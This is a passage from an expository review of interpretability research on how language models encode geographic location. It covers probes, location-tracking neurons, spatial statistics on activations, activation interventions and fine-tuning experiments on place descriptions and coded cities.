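which shrinks as $k$ grows. The strongest components are therefore the slow waves. Karkada and colleagues prove that on an evenly spaced grid, the squared error of the best linear probe for two-dimensional positions falls at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of components, so four times as many components should at least halve it. This matches what Gurnee and Tegmark saw with principal components, where a few gave the rough order of places and precise degrees took many more.

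Waves would also explain some of the trouble with held-out continents, because a probe could fail to extrapolate even from a perfectly orderly map of this kind. Suppose positions run from −1 to 1 and a component follows one full wave, $\sin(180° \times x)$. A probe trained only on places near the middle, at −0.2 and 0.2, would learn a weight of 0.34. At 0.9, the wave has fallen most of the way back to zero, so the probe would predict 0.1. If the wave were half as fast, a probe trained on the same places would predict about 0.65 for a place at 1, which is on the correct side but too close to the middle.

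The evidence that real places follow the theory is weaker than the evidence for dates. Karkada and colleagues measured how co-occurrence changes with separation for months and years, and found that the exponential form fit well. For geography, they compared the predicted waves across the 48 contiguous US states with word vectors, a text-embedding model and the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. They chose the theory's two settings by eye and judged the agreement the same way. They also left out Gemma's strongest component, which mainly reflected whether a state's name had two tokens, as "West Virginia" does.

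They didn't use bare names for Gemma, either. The prompt was "The location of the US state" followed by the name, so the test can't show what the name alone would produce. A related test with months did vary the prompt. The vector for "May" is out of place on the circle of months because "may" is also an ordinary verb. When the prompt was only the word, the vector stayed out of place through all the layers, but after "The month of the year is", it moved towards its proper position through the layers. A question before an ambiguous town name such as Nice could help in the same way.

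### Removing the words that occur together

The map may not depend on sentences that mention two places together, as a test on the months of the year suggests. Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to what chance would predict, which deletes the information in sentences that mention two months. In vectors with 1,000 numbers each, the months still formed a circle in the right order, leaving aside the ambiguous "May".

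The information survives because other words carry it too. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover the order, whereas adding number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help. Pairs of months account for only 144 entries in a table that covers 25,000 words, so deleting them barely affects a pattern found across much of the vocabulary.

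Karkada and colleagues say that a similar argument applies to geography, but they don't repeat the deletion for places. The argument seems plausible, because Lyon and Grenoble would both appear near "Rhône" and "Alps" even if no sentence named both cities. This is also why latent semantic analysis could work on newspaper samples in which many pairs of cities never shared a paragraph.

Barenholtz looked for words that might play this role for the world's places. Names of places further east had GloVe vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of places further west were closer to the names of American universities, such as "ucla" and "purdue". Names of southern places were closer to "mozambican" and "dengue". The strongest correlations between a word's similarity to place names and the places' coordinates were about 0.45. A probe can combine many such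 clues, even though no single word gives a coordinate.

### Whether decoded coordinates have to be memorised

These results undermine the argument that a probe can only find coordinates if the model has memorised them. The Wikipedia entity vectors, which gave an R² of 0.79, were trained on the words around links to each place. Those words would rarely include the place's coordinates, except in tables that list them, because Wikipedia usually prints a town's coordinates in the town's own article. Karkada and colleagues removed every number with a decimal point from the text before training their word vectors, so a figure such as "45.76" could not have contributed to the pattern they found across the US states.

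Llama-2's median error is 758 km, against 2,448 km for the entity vectors, but the source of the improvement is unknown. Llama-2 may have richer associations because it learned from far more text, it may have a better map, or it may have memorised the coordinates of well-known places.

The size of the error limits how much recall can explain. Coordinates memorised only to the whole degree would be off by less than 160 km. The probe's median error is 758 km, so for most places it evidently isn't recovering such figures, either because the activations at the name don't contain them or because a linear probe can't decode them.

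All of this concerns names on their own. Barenholtz makes no claim about the prompting results and did not test a model that was about to answer a coordinate question. Static vectors are still a useful baseline for such a test because they don't change with the prompt. When a question improves a probe's score, as it did for the French towns and for Qwen's landmark photographs, the improvement must come from how the model processed the prompt.

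## Neurons that track location in Llama-2 and Mistral

A probe can find location information that a model doesn't use. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore searched Llama-2 for individual neurons that track location, then switched two of them off to see which of the model's predictions got worse.

### From a probe to a neuron

A neuron's input weights determine which direction in the residual stream it responds to, and its output weights determine which direction it adds to. Both contain as many numbers as an activation, so Gurnee and Tegmark could compare them with the weights of a trained probe. They looked for neurons with a high cosine similarity,

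$$\cos(w, d) = \frac{w \cdot d}{\|w\|\,\|d\|}$$

where $w$ holds the neuron's weights and $d$ the probe's. The result is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

In the toy model with Oslo, Cairo and Lisbon, the latitude probe had the weights (−4.5, 8.5). Suppose a neuron has the input weights (−1, 2). Its cosine similarity with the probe is 21.5 / (2.24 × 9.62), or almost exactly 1. The dot product of the neuron's weights with each city's activation is 4 for Oslo, −1 for Lisbon and −3 for Cairo, which is the right order from north to south. Rome gets 0.3, which correctly puts it between Lisbon and Oslo.

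Gurnee and Tegmark did the same with the real activations and found that the values from the most similar neurons depended strongly on where a place was, for every kind of place in the data.

A neuron is a different kind of evidence from a probe because its weights are set differently. Ridge regression fits a probe's weights to known coordinates, so the probe can learn where each country is from the researcher's labels. Llama-2's training adjusted the neuron's weights only to improve next-token prediction. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore treat a probe as a rough upper bound on how well the model represents location and a single neuron as a lower bound, since a model probably spreads each feature over many neurons.

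The choice of neuron still depended partly on coordinates. Llama-2-7B has 11,008 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 350,000 in total. The cosine similarity of two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so the best of 350,000 random neurons would reach about 0.07 by chance. Chance would not explain a much higher similarity. But location accounts for much of the variation in the activations, so many arbitrary directions would correlate with latitude to some extent. Scores for randomly chosen neurons would show how unusual the selected ones are.

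The projection is also not quite the value that the neuron takes. In Llama-2, a neuron has two sets of input weights, $g$ and $u$, and its value for an activation $x$ is

$$f(g \cdot x) \times (u \cdot x)$$

where $f$ is close to zero for strongly negative inputs. So $u \cdot x$ could follow latitude perfectly while the neuron stayed near zero for most places. Output weights tell us even less about when a neuron is active, because they only determine what it adds to the residual stream.

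Searching along a probe's direction also limits what a researcher can find. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for neurons that track the size of numbers. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation, they found only those whose activation rose or fell steadily as the numbers grew. A ranking that allowed for peaks also found neurons that responded most to numbers in the middle of the range, in all 17 models they tested. Similarly, Gurnee and Tegmark's search would tend to miss a neuron that responds only to places near the equator.

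### Switching off two space neurons

To test whether Llama-2-7B uses its space neurons, Gurnee and Tegmark ran it on Wikipedia articles about places and about recent art and entertainment. They then set one neuron to zero, ran the model again and listed the ten predictions that worsened most. They did this for two space neurons in layer 20. The table gives three shortened contexts from each list.

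| Neuron set to zero | Text before the prediction | Correct next token | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L20.7573 | Bom Jesus has a tropical savanna climate (Köppen | Aw | 2.107 |
| L20.7573 | highest temperatures at the end of the dry season in | March | 1.960 |
| L20.7573 | In January, the average temperature is 1 | 8 | 1.930 |
| L20.7423 | Mount Etna, one of the tallest active volcanoes in | Europe | 1.971 |
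| L20.7423 | a goalkeeper for Portugal who took part in the 198 | 4 | 1.631 |
| L20.7423 | Mount Elbrus, the highest mountain in | Europe | 1.246 |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. With natural logarithms, an increase of 2.107 divides that probability by $e^{2.107}$, or about 8. This would lower it from 80% to 10%, for example, which is a large effect for one neuron out of 350,000.

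All ten contexts for L20.7573 are about climate. In seven, the correct continuation is a code from the Köppen system, which classifies climates by letters, such as "Aw" for tropical savanna and "Am" for tropical monsoon. In the other three, it is a month or a temperature. For L20.7423, the correct token is "Europe" in five contexts and "Western" or "Southern", presumably followed by "Europe", in two more. The remaining three concern the Iberian Peninsula and what look like European football tournaments.

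None of these texts contains a request for coordinates. If the ablations are a fair guide, the model uses these neurons when writing ordinary prose about climates and continents, not only when answering coordinate questions. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that a location signal exists only when the prompt contains a request for it.

It is much weaker evidence that the neurons represent coordinates. A neuron that responded to everything European would correlate with latitude and longitude across a world dataset, because Europe is further north than most other places and lies near the middle of the longitude range. L20.7423 could be such a neuron. L20.7573 could respond to tropical climates, and six of its seven Köppen contexts already contain the word "tropical". The model may need the neuron to turn that description into a code, which requires no estimate of latitude.

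The effect of setting a neuron to zero is also hard to interpret when the neuron tracks a continuous quantity. If low values mean "south" and high values mean "north", zero stands for a particular latitude, so the ablation gives the model a wrong location instead of just removing the information. Setting the neuron to its average value would be a useful comparison.

The lists alone can't support a strong claim. Every neuron has ten contexts where setting it to zero worsens prediction most, and a reader who knows that the neuron correlates with location will look for a geographic theme. The theme here is clear, since Köppen codes are a tiny fraction of Wikipedia's text and their appearance in seven of the ten contexts is not a coincidence. But ten predictions are only one in a million in a corpus of ten million tokens, and they could look geographic even if most of the neuron's effect had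 nothing to do with geography. Gurnee and Tegmark didn't ablate random neurons for comparison. It would be more convincing to choose the location-dependent predictions in advance, then compare the loss on those with the loss on other text, for both space neurons and random neurons from the same layer.

They did use random neurons for comparison in a test on dates. The prompts named a song, film or book and its creator and ended with "was written in 19". Fixing one time neuron at a range of values changed the predicted decade in all three cases, and they also ran the test on nine other neurons from the same layer. They report no equivalent test for location, which might fix a space neuron while the model completes "Lyon is in the country of" and check whether the answers move north or south with the neuron's value.

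Some evidence suggests it might fail. Wu and colleagues picked out the neurons that responded most selectively to particular concepts, including cities. On the data used to pick them, a typical neuron's average responses to its own concept and to other inputs were about 6 standard deviations apart. On new data the gap was about 2, and for several concepts it was smaller than for made-up concepts. Fixing one of these neurons at a high value damaged the model's output without making it write about the concept. Adding a whole direction worked much better. A "Paris" direction steered a neutral story towards the Eiffel Tower while the text stayed fluent.

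### Moran's I and the maps in Mistral

In a 2025 study, De Sabbata and colleagues looked for geographic information in Mistral-7B-Instruct without training a probe. They gave the model 20,343 place names from the UK, Italy and four US states, each followed by a region, as in "Loughborough, England". The prompts didn't ask for coordinates or anything else. For each place, they recorded 4,096 activations at each of three layers and checked whether nearby places had similar values.

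They call these numbers neurons, but each is one position in the normalised residual-stream vector, recorded after the attention block and before the feed-forward block. Llama-2's space neurons, by contrast, are inside the feed-forward block. To avoid confusion, the Mistral ones are called units here.

Moran's I is a standard measure of whether neighbours resemble each other:

$$I = \frac{N}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{ij}} \times \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{ij}(x_i - \bar{x})(x_j - \bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

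Here $N$ is the number of places, $x_i$ is a unit's value for place $i$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average value. The weight $w_{ij}$ measures how strongly places $i$ and $j$ count as neighbours, for example 1 if they are adjacent and 0 if they aren't. The score rises when two neighbours' values are both above or both below average, and falls when they are on opposite sides of it. With many places and no spatial pattern, the score is close to zero.

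Take four towns in a line from north to south, with only adjacent towns as neighbours:

| Pattern | Values from north to south | Moran's I |
|---|---|---|
| Steady gradient | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.33 |
| Two regions | 1, 1, 4, 4 | 0.33 |
| Jumbled | 1, 4, 2, 3 | −0.87 |

For the gradient, the values differ from the average by −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The products for the three neighbouring pairs are 0.75, −0.25 and 0.75, which add up to 1.25, or 2.5 when each pair counts in both directions. The squared differences add up to 5 and the weights to 6, so $I = (4/6) \times (2.5/5) = 0.33$.

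The two-region pattern gets exactly the same score. Moran's I therefore can't distinguish a unit that tracks position from one that only responds to which of two regions the prompt names. This is a serious limitation in an experiment where every prompt names a region.

De Sabbata and colleagues counted a unit as spatial if its Moran's I was at least 0.3 and statistically significant (p < 0.01). Of the 12,288 units in the three layers, 1,841 (14.98%) passed. The threshold of 0.3 probably mattered more than the significance test, because with thousands of places even a faint pattern is significant. They calculated Moran's I separately for the UK, Italy and the four states, so a unit may have had three chances to pass.

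### Patterns that the region's name can explain

De Sabbata and colleagues averaged each unit's value over the whole prompt, so the tokens in the region's name contribute directly to the result. If a place name takes two tokens, the comma takes one and "Northern Ireland" takes two, then the region's name accounts for two of the five tokens averaged. A unit that responds to the word "Northern" would then show a clear cluster in Northern Ireland, even if the model encoded nothing about the towns themselves.

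In several of the published maps, the values follow regional boundaries. One unit in layer 7 has very high values throughout New York State and Northern Ireland, whose names appear in the prompts. In layer 31, the most strongly clustered unit has high values in New York State, low values in Pennsylvania and a patchwork of values in Italy, where the prompts name provinces. One feature of the kind discussed below covers Wales.

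The layer 7 unit's activation also rises gradually from northern to southern Italy, as do the activations of two units in layer 15. No prompt states whether a province is in the north or the south, or asks for coordinates, so this information must come from the model itself.

But the model may have inferred the location from the province's name. Lecce is a southern province as well as a city, and a model that associates "Lecce" with the south will produce a value typical of the south for every village in the province, including villages absent from its training data. With dozens of provinces, a step at each boundary would look like a gradient on a map of the whole country. To find out whether the model locates the villages themselves, the researchers would have to check whether the values also change from north to south within a province.

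England is a cleaner case because every prompt for a place there ends in "England", so the region's name can't account for differences between those places. A layer 15 unit has particularly high values in East Anglia and the East Midlands, and lower ones in London, Birmingham, Liverpool and Manchester. The unit may respond more to rural places than to large cities, which would fit its low values in New York City and Philadelphia. It may also respond to spelling, since names ending in "-by" and "-thorpe" are common in parts of the East Midlands.

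Reading the last token of the place name would remove the region from the measurement completely, because the region comes later in the prompt. But names such as "Verona", which is also a town in New Jersey, would become ambiguous again.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Many of the units mix several areas, such as New York State and Northern Ireland. De Sabbata and colleagues tried to separate these mixtures with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of features, only some of which are active for each input. They trained it with 32,768 features on the layer 15 activations for the same 20,343 places.

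Only 67 of the features, or 0.2%, passed the same threshold for Moran's I. Their maps were easier to interpret than those of the raw units. One feature covered southern Italy, which no prompt mentioned as a region. Another had high values for large cities, including New York, London and Milan. A third covered both north-eastern Italy and north-western England, with high values around Venice and Liverpool. Both cities were major ports, but the feature was low around Genoa, which was also a major port.

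De Sabbata and colleagues take the figure of 0.2% as a sign that the model represents geographic information sparsely and diffusely. The figure may instead reflect how many features went unused, since a reported 99.53% were zero for every place. The 67 spatial features are more than two fifths of the roughly 154 that were ever active. The training set also had fewer places than the autoencoder had features, so most of the features may have had nothing left to represent. De Sabbata and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition needs more work before anyone can draw conclusions from the totals.

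Like the Llama-2 ablations, the Mistral study shows geographic patterns without asking the model for coordinates. But it used only one form of prompt for each area and never intervened on the units or features, so it can't show whether the patterns survive rewording or whether the model uses them.

### Marcus's objection

Soon after the Llama-2 paper appeared, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted its results but rejected the claim that they revealed a world model. In his view, a correlation between activations and locations is no substitute for a map, because people use maps to draw new conclusions. He pointed out that the paper's world map put many North American cities in the Atlantic Ocean. He also noted that texts mention Dallas and Austin together with Texas, so even much simpler methods can recover some geography.

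Marcus quoted a test proposed by Ernie Davis, his co-author on an earlier book. A researcher would pick a city that the probe puts in the Atlantic and ask the model how far it is from a city that the probe places correctly. If the model uses the map, its answer should be wrong in the same way. For example, if the probe placed Boston 1,500 km too far towards Europe, the model should say that Boston is about 3,800 km from London, instead of the true distance of about 5,300 km. Davis bet "very long odds" against the model making such errors.

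Asking for a distance is a good idea, but a correct answer wouldn't settle the matter, because the probe may have caused the mistake on the map. Suppose a model's activations leave some doubt about whether "Boston" means the city in Massachusetts, at 71° W, or the town in Lincolnshire, at 0°. A probe that minimises squared error does best by predicting a longitude between the two. With 80% on Massachusetts and 20% on Lincolnshire, it predicts 57° W, in the ocean south of Newfoundland, even though the model has never represented Boston as being there. A question that also mentions London and kilometres might remove the doubt.

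The opposite result would be more informative. If errors in stated distances tended to match errors in the probe's positions over hundreds of pairs of cities, the match would be hard to explain unless both came from the same internal representation of location. There would be no reason for memorised distances to share the probe's errors.

### Moving a city inside GPT-Neo

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) intervened on model activations to try to answer the objection that probing results are only correlational. They used two small models, GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) and DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion). They gave each model the prompt "The latitude and longitude of [city] is", averaged the activations over all tokens, and trained probes to predict the city's coordinates.

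Next, they trained a separate classifier to identify a city's country from the model's last layer. When they changed the activations in an earlier layer to move the probe's prediction closer to the true location, the classifier's accuracy rose steadily. Moving the prediction away from the true location lowered the accuracy, and random changes made no difference. When they moved the prediction for Tokyo towards Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and the score for Japan fell, but not by enough to change the predicted country.

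This shows that the later layers carry forward whatever the researchers changed, but because they also trained the classifier, it doesn't show that the model itself uses the information.

Their other experiment comes closer. GPT-Neo completed the prompt "[city] is located in the country of", with the city's administrative district included in its name. The researchers changed the layer 12 activation at the last token of the name in 80 small steps, either towards the city's true coordinates or away from them, then let the model finish the sentence.

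| Direction of the change | Accuracy | Average change in the correct country's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the true location | up by 0.18 percentage points | +0.0118 |
| Away from the true location | down to nearly zero | −9.25 |

A logit is the score that a model gives a token before turning the scores into probabilities. If the other logits stay the same, adding 0.0118 to the correct country's logit multiplies its odds by 1.01, while subtracting 9.25 divides them by about 10,000.

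The fall in accuracy to nearly zero was a drop of about 50 percentage points, so the model must have been wrong about half the time to begin with. This makes Chen and colleagues' suggestion that correcting the location barely helped because the model was already close to the limit of its ability doubtful. If the model worked out countries from an internal location, moving thousands of cities to the right place should have corrected more than a handful of answers.

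The huge effect in the other direction may have more to do with the size of the change than with geography. Suppose a linear probe with squared error is off by $e$ degrees. The gradient is proportional to $e$, so each step multiplies the error by a constant:

$$e_{\text{new}} = e\,(1 - c) \ \text{ towards the target}, \qquad e_{\text{new}} = e\,(1 + c) \ \text{ away from it}$$

With $c = 0.1$ and a starting error of 5 degrees, 80 steps towards the target leave an error of about 0.001 degrees, and 80 steps away from it produce an error of more than 10,000 degrees. Longitudes run from −180 to 180, so no two places can differ by more than 360 degrees on this probe's scale. The activation would therefore have left the range that the model normally handles. Chen and colleagues also used a loss based on distance over the globe, for which the steps wouldn't grow like this, but even then only a move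 towards the target has a natural end point. A fair control would push the activation equally far in a random direction. They report random changes for the classifier, but none for the country prompt.

Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that activations can match real geography merely because the statistics of language match it too, and that the model may be using only those statistics. To test this, he proposes adjusting the activations to fit each structure in turn and comparing how much each adjustment helps the model. Chen and colleagues adjusted them to fit only real coordinates. A researcher could use static word vectors to represent the statistics of language, moving "Lyon" towards its position on the map in one run and towards its position among the word vectors in another.

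Williams also argues that accuracy was the wrong way to judge the models. Both had learned only to predict text, so they succeed when they give a probable continuation, even if it is false. For questions about which country a city is in, the probable answer would usually also be the true one.

Interventions on features for particular places have had much clearer effects. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) studied prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Gemma-2-2B. They grouped the model's features by the city, state or capital each seemed to represent, then suppressed the features for one state's places and amplified those for another's. The model gave the new state's capital in 72.8% of 2,450 swaps, compared with 0.7% when they used equal numbers of random features from the same layers.

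This is strong evidence that the model uses the features, but the features represent identities and links, such as Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. A model can answer this prompt without knowing where Dallas, Texas or Austin is. The contrast with GPT-Neo fits the view that models answer questions about countries and capitals from associations, although the two studies differ in too many ways to compare directly.

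### Patching "near" into a stated distance

A question about distance seems more likely to require a map. In *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026) compared two prompts in Gemma 2 2B for each of 249 UK towns and cities. One said the place was "located near the city of", and the other replaced "near" with a distance, such as "two hundred miles from". They used 20 distances, from five miles to a thousand.

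They copied the outputs of feed-forward blocks from the "near" prompt into the distance prompt, five layers at a time, and measured how much closer the next-token probabilities came to those for "near". The measure was

$$D(\text{near}, \text{distance}) - D(\text{near}, \text{patched})$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical sets of probabilities and grows as they differ. A positive result means that the patch made the model behave more as if the prompt had said "near".

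The effect was strongest in the early layers, at the last word of the number, such as "hundred". Effects at "miles" and "from" were weaker and more spread across the layers. Longer distances generally gave larger effects, but "a hundred miles" and "a thousand miles" were exceptions. De Sabbata and colleagues suggest that the model may take these two phrases less literally.

The prompts have different numbers of tokens, which makes the results hard to interpret. "Near" is one token, while "two hundred miles from" is probably four. If the researchers matched tokens in order, counting from "located", they would have replaced the output at "hundred" with the output at "the". The large effect there could come from deleting a number rather than inserting the idea of nearness. They tried padding the shorter prompt and using "geographically near", but saw no clear advantage. They describe the results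 as preliminary.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how the model represents the towns' locations. The two prompts differ only after the place name, so the activations at the name are identical. The change in wording affects how the model processes the relation between the places.

### The same neurons under different prompts

No published study seems to have tested whether L20.7573, L20.7423 or the Mistral units keep their geographic patterns when the prompt changes. Studies of other neurons and features suggest that only some would.

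A single prompt can mislead researchers about what a feature does. In Birardi and Paulo's prompt about Dallas, one feature was active only at the word "is", which suggested that it detected that word. When they tried five related prompts, the feature was active at "is", "the" and "as", and responded most strongly just before "capital". It apparently prepares the model to write "capital". *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which examines how researchers read concepts from neurons, describes the aim as finding neurons that respond across many inputs, so that the effects of any one prompt average out.

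Wu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on numbers. They recorded how each neuron's activation changed as the number in a prompt went from 1 to 40, first written in digits ("17") and then in words ("seventeen"). For neurons that responded most strongly to numbers in the middle of the range, the two curves had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.70 in Llama, Phi and Mistral models, against 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. So these neurons track partly magnitude and partly the form of the input. The correlation for random neurons is surprisingly high, so without this baseline a researcher could easily overrate the stability of a space neuron.

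The nearest equivalent for space is *From Text to Space* (2025), in which Llama-3.1-8B navigated a five-by-five grid that the researchers described in several formats. They found 448 units that correlated with the agent's horizontal position in every format, mostly in the middle and later layers. Other units tracked position in only some formats. This shows that a language model can have units for position that don't depend on wording. But the prompt supplied the position, whereas with "Lyon" the model has to supply it from what it learned in training.

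In contrast, *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that features involved in spatial reasoning overlapped little between tasks about relations, orientation and coordinates. It concludes that models construct spatial information when the format of the task makes it accessible and don't maintain it across tasks. These tasks didn't involve place names either, and they differed in what the model had to work out, which is a bigger change than rewording a question about the same city.

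Representations may normally have some parts that stay the same across prompts and others that change. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which features contribute to a probe's reading for concepts such as toxicity and sentiment. The contributing features varied considerably over 100 prompts, but those that best predicted the reading appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. If location works similarly, a prompt containing only a place name and one asking for its coordinates would share a core of features and differ in the rest.

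Some neurons' activity depends on the question being asked. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a neuron that is active at the word "is" when a prompt refers to a state capital. Changing the strength of this one neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the paper's examples. A model that recalls coordinates on request might have similar neurons for latitude, active just before the digits and inactive when the prompt contains only a place name. Gurnee and Tegmark's search wouldn't have found them, because it started from probes that read activations at the place name, before any answer begins.

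## Models taught new locations in fine-tuning

It is hard to know how often Lyon's coordinates appeared in Llama-2's training text, so it is hard to tell whether a probe has found memorised figures. Fine-tuning avoids part of this problem because the experimenter writes the extra training examples and knows which links between places and coordinates they contain. If the model can then handle a location or answer a question that was not in the examples, it can't simply be repeating one of them.

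A fine-tuned model still has the knowledge it learned in pretraining, so some experimenters hide the names. *Learning New Facts with QLoRA* (2026) used facts from OpenStreetMap about towns with 5,000 to 80,000 people, such as which road is nearest to a shop. It replaced each name with a code like POI-TRAIN-00001 and worded its test questions differently from the training examples.

### Airbnb descriptions from two cities

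Chu and colleagues, in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, kept the real place names but controlled which parts of a city the models were fine-tuned on. They used a language model to extract short statements about location, such as "three blocks from the nearest beach", from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London. This gave about 226,000 pairs of coordinates and descriptions for Los Angeles and 220,000 for London. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B on these pairs to write a description when given a location.

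They divided each city into a grid, with cells about 550 m across in Los Angeles and 1.2 km in London, and withheld a random fifth of the cells from training. They define geospatial memory as the ability to recover descriptions at locations seen in training, and spatial generalisation, which they also call geospatial reasoning, as the ability to predict suitable descriptions for locations in the withheld cells.

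Each model received the location in one of these forms:

- the identifier of a grid cell
- a geohash, a nine-character code in which places that share their opening characters lie in the same larger rectangle
- coordinates as text, to six decimal places
- a continuous encoding, which is a list of 144 numbers that change smoothly with position and that a trained layer converts into a vector in place of a token
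- the text coordinates followed by the continuous encoding.

The table shows BERTScore, which measures how close in meaning the generated descriptions are to the Airbnb hosts' own. The scores for fine-tuned models are averages over the three models.

| Location given as | Los Angeles: observed | Los Angeles: withheld | London: observed | London: withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid cell | 0.539 | 0.491 | 0.559 | 0.518 |
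| Geohash | 0.553 | 0.538 | 0.573 | 0.540 |
| Text coordinates | 0.559 | 0.537 | 0.578 | 0.557 |
| Continuous encoding | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.573 | 0.561 |
| Text and continuous | 0.555 | 0.546 | 0.576 | 0.561 |
| Random training description | 0.441 | – | 0.466 | – |
| Descriptions from the four nearest training locations | – | 0.521 | – | 0.531 |

Text coordinates gave the best recall of observed places on average, although gpt-oss-20b did better with the continuous encoding in London. In withheld regions, all three models did better with the continuous encoding than with text coordinates in both cities. Performance fell between observed and withheld regions by about 0.022 with text coordinates and about 0.009 with the continuous encoding.

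Some of these gaps are tiny. In the withheld parts of London, for example, Gemma scored 0.560 with text and 0.562 with the encoding. Chu and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once for each form of location, so they can't say how much the scores would vary between runs.

The scores also rise when a model writes like an Airbnb host. Before fine-tuning, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen scored lower than descriptions picked at random from the training data. Chu and colleagues take this to mean that the models knew little about either city, but the models may just have written in the wrong style. The grid scores give a rough estimate of the effect of style. A withheld cell's identifier never appeared in training, so the model can infer almost nothing from it about where the cell is. The grid models still reached 0.491 in withheld parts of Los Angeles, 0.05 above the random descriptions. Text coordinates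 added another 0.046, which presumably does depend on location.

Withholding cells here was a much milder test than withholding continents, as Barenholtz did. If a fifth of the cells are missing at random, only about one missing cell in 625 has all four neighbours missing too, so the models were mostly filling small gaps between areas they had seen. They did more than copy the neighbours, though, because with every form of location except the grid cell, they beat descriptions copied from the four nearest training locations. The copied descriptions got noticeably worse beyond about 200 m from the nearest training location, while the fine-tuned models declined more gradually.

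### Why the form of the location matters

Text coordinates make good labels for places a model has already seen, but similar strings don't always mean nearby places. The latitudes 34.1000 and 34.9000 differ in one digit but are 89 km apart, while 34.0999 and 34.1000 differ in four digits but are only 11 m apart. A continuous encoding gives neighbouring locations similar inputs, so what the model learns about one carries over to the other.

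Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, separated these two roles. They trained small models from scratch on geometric relations between 5,175 cities, giving each city a code instead of a name or coordinates. They then fine-tuned the models to calculate angles between pairs of cities. The four cities in each training example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test examples mixed the two groups.

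One version of the experiment added a vector computed from each city's true coordinates to the model's activations throughout both stages of training. Accuracy on the mixed examples rose from 0.17 to 0.90. Accuracy stayed at 0.17 when the coordinates were shuffled, so that every city had a consistent vector but the wrong position. The improvement therefore came from the correct geometry rather than from having a unique vector for each city.

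The experimenters supplied the geometry in the continuous encodings, which also limits what we can learn from them about ordinary language models. Text coordinates are closer to a language model's normal input, and models trained on them still generalised, though less well.

### A probe placed just before the answer

Chu and colleagues also probed the fine-tuned models' activations. They asked the model for the latitude and longitude matching a description, and wrote the start of its reply, which repeated the description and ended with "is at". They took the activation at the last token and trained a non-linear probe at each of five layers to predict the coordinates. In most cases the error fell through the later layers and was lowest near the final one.

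The model must write a latitude next, so the probe's error should be low at that point whether the model worked out the position or recalled it. Running the same probe on a prompt that asked for, say, the nearest airport would be more informative, because the model would not need to produce coordinates.

Chu and colleagues argue against recall. The models trained with text coordinates saw the exact figures beside the descriptions, which should have helped the probe if it was detecting memorised figures. The models trained with continuous encodings never saw those figures in fine-tuning, yet the probe did about as well on these models, and often better.

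The comparison is sensible, but the text models may never have had the advantage, because they learned to go from coordinates to a description, the reverse of the probe's prompt. Language models often can't reverse an association learned in only one direction, a failure known as the reversal curse. All the models could also have memorised coordinates for well-known neighbourhoods in pretraining, regardless of their later training.

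Chu and colleagues didn't test the probe on new regions either. They randomly split the descriptions that the language models had trained on into training and test sets for the probe. Several descriptions with identical coordinates can come from the same listing, and one listing in the paper yields six. With an even split, if one of those six is in the test set, the chance that none of the other five is in the training set is only 1 in 32. A low error could therefore come partly from recognising a listing, or the street next to it. The withheld grid cells would have made a better test set, and they were already available.

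### Activations and answers without a coordinate question

In a separate analysis, Chu and colleagues asked the models to describe locations across each city. They took the activation at the point where the reply would begin, sorted the activations into ten clusters, and marked the clusters on a map. The clustering used no coordinates, so the researchers' labels couldn't have supplied the layout.

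The clusters formed fairly compact regions in models trained with continuous encodings. With text coordinates, they roughly followed position for Qwen and Gemma but were scattered for gpt-oss-20b. Geographic patterns can therefore appear without a request for coordinates, though the prompt did contain the location. The activations may also reflect what the model is about to write. With continuous encodings, the coasts around Santa Monica and Long Beach fell into one cluster, although they are nearly 40 km apart. Both have beaches, and the encoding alone didn't group them.

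A small test with Gemma changed the question. For seven withheld locations in Los Angeles, the model had to complete a sentence giving the distance to the city's main airport. The published answers give these figures:

| Version of Gemma | Correlation with true distance | Average error (miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −0.05 | 6.5 |
| Grid cell | 0.43 | 4.7 |
| Text coordinates | 0.75 | 8.5 |
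| Continuous encoding | 0.90 | 5.6 |
| Text and continuous | 0.79 | 8.1 |

The grid version had the smallest average error because it always answered between 10.5 and 14 miles, and the true average was about 12. The text version's answers were too high but, unlike the original model's, rose with the true distance. So fine-tuning on descriptions also affected the answers to a differently worded prompt. However, seven locations is very few. Hosts are also likely to mention the distance to the airport, so the subject may not have been new to the models.

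### Finding out which city is City 50337

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) made the gap between training and test much wider. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337", then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on distances and compass directions between these coded cities and known ones. A typical example paired a question about the distance from Santiago to City 50337 with the answer, 11,800 km. No example contained the coded city's coordinates or real name.

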